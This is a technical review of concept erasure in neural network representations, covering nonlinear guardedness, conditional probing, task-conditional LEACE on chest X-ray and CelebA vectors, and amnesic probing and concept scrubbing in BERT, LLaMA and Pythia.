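*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* aims for perfect nonlinear guardedness. It seeks a function h such that h(X) is independent of the concept and retains as much information about X as any deterministic function with that property can. The paper assumes that the representation is X = f(U, Z), where Z is the concept and U is everything else about the input, that U and Z are independent, and that different pairs (U, Z) always give different vectors. To find h, one trains an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses the input and a decoder network that reconstructs it. The encoder computes h(X), and the decoder receives both h(X) and the concept label, so it can reproduce the original vector even if h(X) contains nothing about the concept.

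The retention theorem states that if the decoder reconstructs X perfectly and h(X) is independent of Z, then

$$I(X;h(X)) = H(X\mid Z) = H(U).$$

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* uses the chain rule to derive an upper limit of H(X|Z) on retention. A deterministic eraser whose output h(X) is independent of the concept Z falls below this limit by H(X|h(X), Z), the uncertainty about X that remains once h(X) and Z are known. With a perfect decoder this uncertainty is zero, so the encoder reaches the limit and satisfies both parts of the definition. H(X|Z) equals H(U) because X and U determine each other once Z is known.

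A deterministic map can reach the limit here because U is independent of Z, so every group has the same probabilities up to relabelling. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the output and the group together determine the input, so a perfect decoder exists.

The independence of U and Z is a strong assumption. In the biographies, for example, an eraser should preserve occupation, which correlates with gender. The paper tests violations of the assumption in a simulation where U has three coordinates and the concept, which takes four values, depends on the first coordinate to an adjustable degree. A neural attacker stayed near the chance level of 25% at every strength of dependence. The other two coordinates remained almost perfectly predictable from the erased vectors, while the first became gradually harder to recover as the dependence grew. An eraser should behave this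 way, but the simulated data are much simpler than BERT vectors.

The paper also proves that a small reconstruction error means little of U is lost, provided U can be computed from X and Z by a function that doesn't amplify small errors too much. This result doesn't require independence, so it places no limit on how much information about the concept remains, and the paper has no separate guarantee for approximate erasure.

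### Results with the autoencoder

In practice, the encoder and decoder are small neural networks trained to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X-d(h(X),Z)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(h(X),Z),$$

where d is the decoder and λ sets the strength of the erasure. As in Obliviator, HSIC measures what is left of the concept. The difference is that the autoencoder uses reconstruction to preserve other information. The paper argues that a high HSIC between X and h(X) is not the same as high mutual information. Shrinking the erased vectors leaves mutual information unchanged but can lower HSIC as far as one likes, as with the four points.

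On the biographies, the paper compares the autoencoder, which uses no profession labels, with both versions of Obliviator. These are approximate profession accuracies at similar levels of gender accuracy:

| Source of the vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
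| Llama | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The majority baseline for gender is 53.7%, so the last row compares the methods while a good deal of gender information is still available. On BERT vectors, the strongest setting lowered gender accuracy to 54.7% and profession accuracy from 80.5% to 72.3%.

The advantage over Obliviator is large, but the paper's method of selecting runs is a weakness. It trains each method with five random seeds and reports the seed with the best trade-off between task accuracy and leakage. Measured leakage is low when an eraser works well, but also when the attackers happen to train badly, so choosing the best seed favours runs in which the attackers trained badly. The paper trains each attacker three times and counts the highest accuracy, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

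Toxicity was harder to remove than gender. The experimenters used vectors from Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, and had the decoder rebuild each vector with the label "non-toxic". New probes still predicted the original toxicity label with 77.1% accuracy, compared with 86.8% on the unedited vectors and 50% by chance. The topic of a prompt alone predicts the label with 71.4% accuracy, so removing the remaining signal would also remove information about the topic.

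### Attackers near chance and vectors that still depend on the concept

The main attacker in the autoencoder paper is a neural network with five hidden layers, the strongest its authors found in a search. They also attacked the BERT vectors with three other methods, including k-nearest neighbours, which predicts the most common label among the most similar training vectors. The mention task in the table is to predict whether a tweet mentions another user.

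| Attacker | Gender (biographies) | Race (mention task) | Race (sentiment task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine (RBF) | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |
| Majority baseline | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |

The nearest-neighbour attacker, the simplest of them, did best in the first two columns. On the mention task, its accuracy of 57.3% is well above the baseline, while the four-layer network recovered much less. A predictor that assigns probability 0.573 to each nearest-neighbour answer would gain about 0.015 bits. Test noise aside, the vectors are therefore not 0.01-guarded against such predictors, though the network's result alone might have suggested they were.

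On the sentiment task, all three attackers scored within about one point of the baseline. This could mean that the vectors are independent of race, or that they still depend on race in a way these attackers can't detect.

To find out, the experimenters ran a permutation test, which doesn't involve an attacker. They computed HSIC on held-out tweets and compared it with the values obtained after randomly shuffling the race labels 500 times. If the vectors and race are independent, the real value should be among the highest 5% only one time in twenty. They repeated the test on 20 separate samples of each size and counted how often it rejected independence:

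| Erased vectors | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention task | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Sentiment task | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

For the unedited BERT vectors, the test rejected independence in all 20 samples at every size. Erasure reduced the dependence that HSIC measures by a factor of at least 84 on the mention task and 67 on the sentiment task, but didn't remove all of it. If the erased vectors were independent of race, the probability of ten or more rejections in 20 samples would be about one in 90 million.

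The sentiment vectors are the clearest case, because they still depend on race even though none of the three additional attackers found a useful signal in them. Tests on only 1,000 tweets at a time would have shown no evidence of this dependence with either method. Neither set of tweet vectors meets the paper's definition of perfect nonlinear guardedness, which requires exact independence.

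## Decodability and removal beyond a known label

In the 80% split of the tweets, someone who knows only a tweet's sentiment can guess its author's race correctly 80% of the time. An attacker's score on the tweet vectors combines that guess with whatever the vectors add. Probing has the same problem. The word "the" is nearly always an article, so a probe can predict its part of speech without using BERT's processing of context. In both cases, we want to know what the representation adds beyond the sentiment or the word itself.

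### Conditional usable information

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend usable information to this question. Let B be the baseline, meaning whatever is already known, and let the predictors in V take both B and X as input. The conditional usable information is

$$I_V(X\to Z\mid B) = H_V(Z\mid B) - H_V(Z\mid B,X).$$

An experimenter estimates this quantity by training two probes, one on B joined to a vector of zeros and the other on B joined to X. The estimate is the first probe's held-out log loss minus the second's.

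Optional ignorance must now hold for each input separately, so a predictor must be able to ignore X while still using B. This again rules out negative values. A network with a frozen, random first layer fails the condition because that layer mixes B and X before any trainable weight can act on them separately.

Earlier studies usually trained one probe on X alone and another on B alone, then subtracted the scores. That measures $I_V(X\to Z)-I_V(B\to Z)$, which can be very different from the conditional information. Suppose a label consists of two independent fair bits, with the first in B and the second in X. Each provides 1 bit, so the difference is zero, but the conditional information is 1 bit because X contains exactly the bit that B lacks. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a representation that encodes part of speech only where the word alone doesn't determine it. Few words are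 ambiguous, so this representation would score far below the baseline and look useless.

The two measures differ by an interpretable amount:

$$I_V(X\to Z\mid B) - \big[I_V(X\to Z)-I_V(B\to Z)\big] = H_V(Z\mid X)-H_V(Z\mid B,X) = I_V(B\to Z\mid X).$$

The two measures differ by what the baseline still adds once X is known. Subtraction therefore penalises a representation for losing any baseline information that V could use, and the measures agree only if it has lost none.

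### Do later layers forget grammar?

Hewitt and Liang suggested that comparisons between a network's layers might partly reflect how easily a probe can identify the word from each layer. Conditioning on the word vectors at the input, layer 0, removes that influence. In ELMo, subtraction gives 0.20 bits about coarse parts of speech at layer 1 and 0.16 at layer 2, while conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. The decline is half as large with conditional probing because subtraction also includes the loss of information that layer 0 already had.

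The effect is clearer in RoBERTa, which has twelve layers above its word vectors. These values, in bits, follow from the log losses that Hewitt and colleagues report for linear probes:

| Property | Subtraction, layer 7 | Subtraction, layer 12 | Conditional, layer 7 | Conditional, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 0.210 | 0.175 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| Dependency label | 0.828 | 0.722 | 0.857 | 0.784 |
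| Named entities | 0.221 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.188 | 0.076 |

Measured by subtraction, RoBERTa's last layers lose 17% of the information that layer 7 adds about parts of speech, compared with 3% when measured conditionally. A linear probe mostly loses access to the word's usual part of speech at layer 12, while the information that depends on context stays accessible. Information about sentiment declines under both measures.

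In theory, the conditional value can't be lower than the subtracted one. But for sentiment at ELMo's first layer, the conditional value is 0.17 bits and the subtracted value is 0.18. At RoBERTa's fourth layer, giving the probe layer 0 as well raised its held-out loss from 0.545 to 0.549 bits. Differences of a hundredth of a bit on the sentiment task are therefore within the probes' error.

### Which baseline, and how much is there to find?

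The baseline can be any feature. Zhang and colleagues use conditional usable information to test whether one feature of a text is sufficient to predict its label. In a dataset of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the full text gave a small language model 0.649 bits of usable information about the label, and a list of offensive words alone gave 0.563. The words count as sufficient if the rest of the text adds no more than a stated tolerance. It adds 0.086 bits, so they are sufficient at a tolerance of 0.1 bits but not at 0.01. The result therefore depends on the tolerance, as it does for guardedness.

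Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a gain over the baseline should also be compared with the most that the full input could add. He trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies of one effect. The right weights depend on how much the true effects vary between studies, which the model has to infer. He used a linear probe to predict the logarithm of the studies' total precision, with their reported sampling variances as the baseline. On noisier studies, the conditional gain in R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31, and the gain available from the full input fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The model had captured about 95% of the available gain both times, so the drop came from less informative data rather than a worse representation.

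Garg also compared well-known probes with classifiers that use simple features of the input. Probes on the language model Llama-2-Chat identify attributes such as a user's age and education with 94% to 98% accuracy, but a classifier that only counts short sequences in the conversation reaches 92% to 98%. Role-playing models wrote these conversations to reveal the attributes. By contrast, a text classifier trained on true and false comparisons of numbers performs at chance (49%) when judging whether Spanish–English translations are correct, while the published probes reach 97%.

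A third case is a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe for whether each square is black, white or empty reaches 74% accuracy. A predictor that uses only who placed each disc, ignoring later flips, reaches 80%. Garg concludes that disc placement accounts for the probe's accuracy. However, the comparison gives only the difference between two accuracies, so the network could still encode some information about flips while losing some about placement. In fact, when the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe reaches 99%.

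### Two ways of knowing a label

In the Othello result, a disc's colour is an exclusive-or of whose disc it is and which player is to move. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "theirs" and white is to move. A linear probe can't combine the two facts this way, even with the player's colour added as an input. Training one linear probe for positions where black is to move and another for positions where white is to move would help.

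Conditional usable information for "linear predictors" can refer to two families of predictors. Suppose the known variable is a task label Y with values 0 and 1. Let q be the share of examples with Y = 1, and let $c_y$ be the covariance between X and the concept Z among examples with Y = y. A probe with separate weights for each label gains nothing from X exactly when $c_0$ and $c_1$ are both zero. If the probe instead has one set of weights and takes Y as an extra input, the derivative of the log loss is $-[(1-q)c_0+qc_1]$ when its weights on X are zero, so it gains nothing from X whenever the weighted average of the two covariances is zero, even if neither covariance is.

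He and colleagues give the extreme case. Let Y and Z be independent fair bits and let X be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ. X is then independent of Z, so the concept is erased by the strictest definition. But anyone who knows Y can compute Z from X, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit. A probe with separate weights for each value of Y extracts all of it, but one with shared weights extracts nothing, because $c_0$ is ¼ and $c_1$ is −¼, and they cancel.

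Task-conditional guardedness lets the predictor of the concept use separate weights for each task label. A map h satisfies the linear version if, within each task label, the mean of h(X) is the same for every value of the concept.

### What a diagnosis reveals about treatment

He and colleagues apply this to hospitals that share image vectors instead of X-rays, using 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The recipient may learn whether an image shows a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The protected concept is whether the patient has a chest tube, because a tube reveals earlier invasive treatment.

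| | Tube | No tube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 | 3,196 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 | 16,041 |
| Total | 1,423 | 17,814 | 19,237 |

Of the images with a tube, 88.1% show a pneumothorax, against 10.9% of those without. The difference is the association,

$$\beta = P(Y=1\mid Z=1)-P(Y=1\mid Z=0) \approx 0.77.$$

Someone who has only the diagnosis can use it as a score for the tube, with ties between images that share a diagnosis. The AUROC of this score is

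$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\beta}{2} \approx 0.886.$$

Tube status has an entropy of 0.381 bits, and the diagnosis provides 0.149 of them, so the image can add at most 0.231 bits. He and colleagues use "imputation" for inference from the label alone and "conditional leakage" for whatever the vector adds to it.

The two are easy to confuse in an audit. If h(X) contains no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, it predicts the tube no better than a noisy copy of the diagnosis would, and no attacker can exceed 0.886. A higher score therefore proves conditional leakage, but a lower score does not rule it out, because the attacker may rank images with different diagnoses badly and still separate tube from no tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

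Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, rely on the weaker inference. They try to erase gender from image vectors sent over a noisy channel while keeping the vectors useful for predicting smiling. Their attacker identifies gender with 54.8% accuracy, below the 58.0% that the true smiling label allows, and they conclude that the vectors reveal no more about gender than the smiling prediction does. But a second attacker, given only the system's smiling predictions, reached 57.4%. By their description, the receiver computes these predictions from the protected vectors, so the best attacker on the vectors must do at least as well. The 54.8% is therefore at least partly due to a weak attacker.

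### Why the two guarantees conflict

The covariance between the representation and the concept has two sources. Let $m_y$ be the average vector among examples with task label y, and $r_y$ the share of those examples that have the concept. The law of total covariance states that a covariance is the average covariance within groups plus the covariance between the group averages. Here this means

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(r_1-r_0)(m_1-m_0).$$

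The last term arises because the vector predicts the task label and the task label predicts the concept. It would be there even if the vector contained nothing about the concept beyond that label.

The identity holds for any representation, including an erased one. Overall linear guardedness makes the left side zero, so, with primes for the erased vectors,

$$(1-q)\,c_0' + q\,c_1' = -\,q(1-q)(r_1-r_0)(m_1'-m_0').$$

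If the task and the concept are associated, $r_1-r_0$ is nonzero. If the erased vectors still carry a linear task signal, $m_1'-m_0'$ is nonzero too. When both hold, $c_0'$ and $c_1'$ can't both be zero, so the concept is linearly decodable within at least one task label. Even a probe with shared weights can use this signal, because the left side is the average that such a probe responds to. SPLINCE is designed to preserve the covariance with the task, so it guarantees this leak whenever the task and the concept are associated.

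The conflict remains even under full independence. Suppose h(X) is independent of the concept Z both overall and within each task label Y. For each value of Z, the distribution of h(X) is a mixture of its distributions for Y = 0 and Y = 1, in proportions that depend on Z. Overall independence requires these mixtures to be equal, which is possible only if the two distributions are equal, and then h(X) contains no information about the task label.

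A small example shows what overall erasure does to the vectors. Let half the examples have Y = 1, let Z agree with Y nine times in ten, whichever value Y has, and let the representation be the pair (Y, Z). Its covariance with Z is (0.2, 0.25). After LEACE the only linear function left, up to scale, is Y − 0.8Z:

| | Z = 1 | Z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Y = 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

The average is 0.1 for both values of Z, as linear guardedness requires. But once Y is known, the number gives Z away completely.

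Task performance also falls. In 81% of the pairs with one example of each task label, the example with Y = 1 has the concept and the other doesn't. Their scores are now 0.2 and 0, a gap of 0.2, whereas Y alone would separate them by 1. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to the score, the AUROC for these pairs is 0.61, compared with 0.92 for a gap of 1. He et al. derive a general result for normally distributed scores with the same spread and the same task separation in both concept groups, in which the separation in these pairs is multiplied by 1 − β.

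### Task-conditional LEACE

He et al. keep the LEACE formula but change the concept it removes. For each task label $y$, they define a variable that equals $Z - r_y$ for examples with that label and 0 for all others. Its covariance with $X$ is $c_y$ times the share of examples with that label. Applying LEACE to the two variables together therefore sets $c_0$ and $c_1$ to zero, with the smallest mean squared change of any affine map that does so.

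The map removes at most two directions. Fitting it requires examples labelled for both the task and the concept, but applying it requires no labels, and the same map applies to every vector. Eid and colleagues instead fit a separate LEACE projection for each task label and use a predicted label to choose which one to apply.

What remains of the overall covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h(X),Z) = (r_1-r_0)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h(X),Y),$$

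which is what the task label itself would produce. For the pair (Y, Z), the map leaves only the linear functions of Y. An observer can still infer Z with an AUROC of 0.9, but only as well as someone who has the task label.

Erasure can also increase conditional leakage. The "oracle" version of LEACE subtracts each concept group's average, and orthogonalisation, which others have proposed for chest X-ray vectors, does the same for a yes-or-no concept. Let the representation be Y alone, so there is no conditional leakage. The group averages are 0.9 and 0.1, and moving both to 0.5 produces the values 0.6 and −0.4 where Z = 1, and 1.4 and 0.4 where Z = 0. All four values differ, so the edited representation reveals Z exactly, while the original revealed nothing about Z beyond what Y does. On the X-ray vectors, orthogonalisation raised a neural attacker's AUROC within diagnoses by 0.066 to 0.142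 compared with the unedited vectors.

### The hospital audit

He and colleagues used vectors from three image models: RAD-DINO, trained on chest radiographs; BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical images and text; and the general-purpose DINOv2. As in their CelebA experiment, they kept the eraser's, attacker's and test data separate. For attacks within a diagnosis, the attacker receives the diagnosis along with the vector. The score is the AUROC among patients with the same diagnosis, averaged over the two diagnoses according to the number of tube/no-tube pairs. These are the AUROCs for RAD-DINO:

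| Prediction | Before erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within a diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within a diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the vectors pass both common audits. A linear probe on the fitting data scores exactly 0.5, as it must, and the attacker given only the vector scores below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis. But the attacker still scores 0.771 at detecting tubes within a diagnosis. In a control run with shuffled tube labels, the same attack rarely exceeded 0.578.

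An auditor who relied on the first row would also choose the wrong eraser. Task-conditional LEACE appears to leak more there because it keeps the association that the diagnosis reveals anyway, but within a diagnosis the two erasers leak almost equally.

LEACE lowers the linear classifier's AUROC by 0.176, while task-conditional LEACE lowers it by 0.042. About 73% of the drop under LEACE comes from pairs in which one image has a tube and the other doesn't, as the (Y, Z) example suggests. Before erasure, the classifier separated treated pneumothoraces from images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube with an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.886 for untreated ones, presumably because the tube itself helped. After LEACE, these AUROCs are 0.614 and 0.808, so treated pneumothoraces became harder to detect than untreated ones. After task-conditional LEACE, they are 0.887 and 0.854.

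Some of the leakage within diagnoses could be sampling error in the eraser, since the data used to fit it included only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. To check, He and colleagues fitted both erasers on the vectors to be released. After LEACE, a linear attacker still reached 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. After task-conditional LEACE, it reached 0.502 and 0.483. The leakage that remains after LEACE therefore comes from its target rather than from sampling error. The neural attacker's score fell from 0.740 to 0.655, which is still far from protection.

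The other two models show the same pattern. This table gives the neural attacker's AUROC within a diagnosis and the AUROC that the linear pneumothorax classifier loses:

| Model | Attacker, before erasure | Attacker, after LEACE | Task loss, LEACE | Task loss, task-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.771 | 0.176 | 0.042 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.723 | 0.169 | 0.041 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.731 | 0.170 | 0.044 |

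For DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, the neural attacker did at most 0.01 better after task-conditional LEACE than after LEACE. All of these results come from one pair of labels at one hospital, and the 170 images with a tube but no pneumothorax carry about half the weight in the scores computed within each diagnosis.

### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

To test many associations, He and colleagues used 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA's celebrity photographs, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept. |β| ranged from 0 to 0.684, and the most strongly associated pair was smiling and high cheekbones. They tested each pair on four image models.

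After LEACE, the attackers' average AUROC among photographs with the same task label was between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the model. They kept 91.5% to 97.3% of the advantage over chance that they had before erasure. Most of this remaining advantage is non-linear. With vectors from CLIP, one of the four models, a linear attacker that knew the task label reached 0.579 overall and 0.619 on the most strongly associated third of the pairs. LEACE removed little of the information that a neural network could use. The conflict between the two targets does little to explain this, since it also happened where β was close to zero.

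Task-conditional LEACE was not meaningfully better than LEACE against these attackers, lowering their AUROC by only another 0.004 to 0.009. It helped on the task, but only for strong associations. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, LEACE lowered linear classifiers' task performance by 0.031 to 0.039 on the pairs of photographs that differ in the concept, and the conditional version avoided about two thirds of that loss. In the third with the weakest associations, the conditional version did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one. Averaged over all 85 pairs, the improvement did not pass the significance test that He and colleagues had fixed in advance.

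The loss from LEACE can be predicted from the unedited vectors alone. The rule about shrinking separation predicted this part of the linear classifiers' loss with an average error of about 0.003, so someone about to release vectors can estimate the loss from overall erasure before choosing it.

### Which target to choose

Overall guardedness suits a recipient who must not infer the concept by any route. For example, an insurer that may not consider past treatment should not infer it from either a diagnosis or an image. This target makes sense only if the recipient doesn't also get the task label, because the label alone predicts the concept with an AUROC of 0.886 in the hospital data. Guardedness must also hold against the predictors the recipient actually uses. LEACE protects only against linear classifiers. After it was applied, the linear pneumothorax score predicted tube status with an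 AUROC of 0.569, but the neural network's score reached 0.880.

Hiding it from everyone requires independence. By the earlier limit, H(Y|Z), such a vector could carry at most 0.50 of the diagnosis's 0.65 bits.

If the recipient is allowed to learn the diagnosis, the hospital has also agreed to share whatever follows from it, and erasing that information damages the task without protecting anyone. The conditional target then fits better, provided that every combination of task label and concept has enough examples.

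The choice also arises in fairness. For the biographies, the conditional target is closer to what the true-positive-rate gap measures, because it equalises the average scores of male and female nurses rather than of men and women overall.

Each target protects a single named concept. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, prove that no representation can be highly useful for a task and also prevent the inference of every attribute other than the task label. A hospital that removes information about chest tubes from its image vectors therefore has no guarantee that a patient's age, or anything else the images show, can't be inferred from them.

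## Interventions on running models

All the attackers so far worked on vectors taken out of a network. They show what a predictor could learn from those vectors, but the network itself may use less. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model had to pick the right value from about 50 candidates and succeeded 25.5% of the time. On trials the model got wrong, a linear probe still recovered the right value from its last layer 73.9% of the time.

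The paper converts both accuracies to nats with Fano's inequality, which gives the minimum mutual information needed to reach a given accuracy. The model's answers carry at least 0.45 nats about the right value, and the probe's accuracy corresponds to about 2.32 nats. The probe's figure covers only the trials with wrong answers, so the paper treats the difference as a rough guide to the amount of unused information, not a measurement of it.

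To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers erase it while the network is running and observe how the output changes.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this test in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They used INLP to erase a grammatical property from BERT's vectors, passed the edited vectors to the rest of the network, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

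Any large edit to a model's vectors can lower its accuracy, so "Amnesic Probing" adds two controls. The first deletes the same number of random directions, and a property counts as used only if erasing it lowers accuracy more than the random deletion does. The second restores the erased labels by attaching a vector for the correct label to each edited vector and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the drop.

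These results are for BERT's last layer when the input includes the word to be predicted. Without any edit, BERT's word accuracy is 94%.

| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Majority baseline | Word accuracy, random erasure | Word accuracy, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 11.4% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
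| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe can easily find where phrases start and end, but erasing this information doesn't hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure. Six properties are too few to rule out a real correlation, so the two rows on phrases are better evidence that a probe can decode a property the network doesn't use at that point.

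Elazar and colleagues also hid each word from BERT and had it predict the missing word. In this setting, erasing information about coarse parts of speech reduced accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but only from 47% to 35% on verbs. BERT now often predicted a noun or a verb where it would normally have predicted a function word.

### Smaller edits and a better control

INLP deletes many directions, so it may also remove information unrelated to the concept. *LEACE* therefore repeats the experiment with 18 coarse part-of-speech tags, erasing them from one BERT layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. A classifier still beat the majority baseline after INLP. Jin and colleagues proved that such counts describe the procedure and aren't the dimension of the concept. The counts still indicate how much else an edit may have deleted.

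Erasing part of speech affected word prediction most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, which had only a mild effect before layer 8. Linear probes for part of speech are most accurate at earlier layers, so the layer where a concept is easiest to probe isn't necessarily the one where erasing it has the largest effect.

The move from layer 6 to layer 11 is weaker evidence against INLP than it seems. After subtracting the effect of deleting equally many random directions, Elazar and colleagues also found INLP's largest effect at layer 11, where it lowered accuracy by 41 points more than random deletion did. The random baseline in *LEACE* removes only 18 dimensions, so it can't be used to measure how much of INLP's effect at layer 6 comes from deleting 360 dimensions.

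Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, gave each eraser its own random control. Each cell gives BERT's word accuracy after erasing the property, then after deleting the same number of random directions:

| Eraser | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
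| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

For the first two properties, INLP did less damage than its random control, so unlike mean projection and LEACE, it provides no evidence that BERT uses them. Restoring the correct labels brought accuracy to almost 97% after LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP had erased dependency labels, presumably because INLP had removed other useful information too.

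However, INLP's random control was too destructive. A BERT vector has 768 coordinates, and INLP used 779 directions for dependency labels. Deleting 779 random directions erases the whole vector, so BERT must give the same answer every time. INLP's own directions overlap, so they remove less. In the version with hidden words, 738 of them lowered the rank of the vectors by only 425, while 738 random directions would lower it by 738, leaving 30 dimensions. Vectors edited by the random control should then have an average cosine similarity of about √(30/768) = 0.20 with the originals, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured 0.19. A fair control has to lower the rank by as much as the eraser does, rather than use the same number of directions.

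A random control that erases the same number of directions may still be too lenient a test of a small edit. Seventeen random directions carry on average 2.2% (17/768) of a BERT vector's variance, but the directions that encode grammar may carry much more. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead uses energy-matched random erasure, which removes an amount of variance comparable to what the targeted edit removes. In its BERT experiments, erasing negation with LEACE at layer 6 lowered accuracy on one task from 59% to 45.7%.

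### Concept scrubbing

Erasing a concept at one layer leaves later layers free to rebuild it. *LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited network wouldn't work, because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive. The procedure fits them in order:

1. Run a sample of text up to the first layer and fit LEACE to the vectors there.
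2. Apply that map to the vectors.
3. Run the edited vectors through the layer to get the inputs to the next one, and fit a new LEACE map to those.
4. Repeat until every layer has its own map.

The experimenters scrubbed part-of-speech information from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia. They fitted the maps on about 4 million tokens, with tags from an automatic tagger, and tested on another 4 million. The table gives the models' log loss in bits per byte of text. "SAL" is spectral attribute removal, and "word frequency" is a baseline that uses only each token's overall frequency, not its context.

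| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. The contrast with random erasure shows that the models depend on the deleted directions, but the size of the increase is hard to interpret.

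At any one layer, LEACE and full-rank SAL are equivalent for a linear predictor that can be retrained. But the later layers of a language model process the edited vectors with their old weights, and for LLaMA 30B the loss differs by 1.2 bits per byte between the two erasers. *LEACE* concludes that SAL alone would have overestimated the effect of part of speech. By the same reasoning, some of the increase in loss under LEACE may come from vectors that the later layers can't process properly.

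Results from the Pythia models support this suspicion. After scrubbing with LEACE, the 160M and 12B models predict text worse than the word-frequency baseline. A model missing only part-of-speech information could still predict from word frequencies. These models seem to have broken down more generally, so their losses don't measure how much they normally rely on grammar.

### What the later layers can compute

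If erasing a concept has no effect on the output, the network may still be using the concept in a form that the erasure left intact. According to *LEACE*, the network can't use the concept if no predictor in V can beat a constant predictor and V is expressive enough relative to the network.

This is the composition condition from earlier, which requires V to include every function that applies the remaining layers and then predicts the concept from the output. Linear predictors generally don't meet this condition when those layers are non-linear.

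Very little computation is needed. On the four points (±1, ±1), which LEACE leaves unchanged, one layer with two hidden units can compute

$$|x_1+x_2| = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2)+\max(0,\,-x_1-x_2),$$

which is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they don't. A linear probe on that layer's output recovers the full bit.

Attention makes the condition harder to meet, because an attention head combines vectors from many positions, while a probe usually reads one. Suppose the vectors at two positions each contain a random sign, and the concept is whether the signs agree. Each vector alone is independent of the concept, but an attention head followed by a small network can compute the concept from both. To meet the condition, V would therefore have to include predictors that read every vector available to the later layers.

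Real networks recover erased concepts. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. After erasure at higher layers, they fell 17 to 46 points short. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports a faster recovery. After LEACE erased a measure of an object's spatial extent, it took only one attention sub-layer for the measure to become almost as linearly decodable as before. The paper notes that the network might have rebuilt the old representation or formed a different one.

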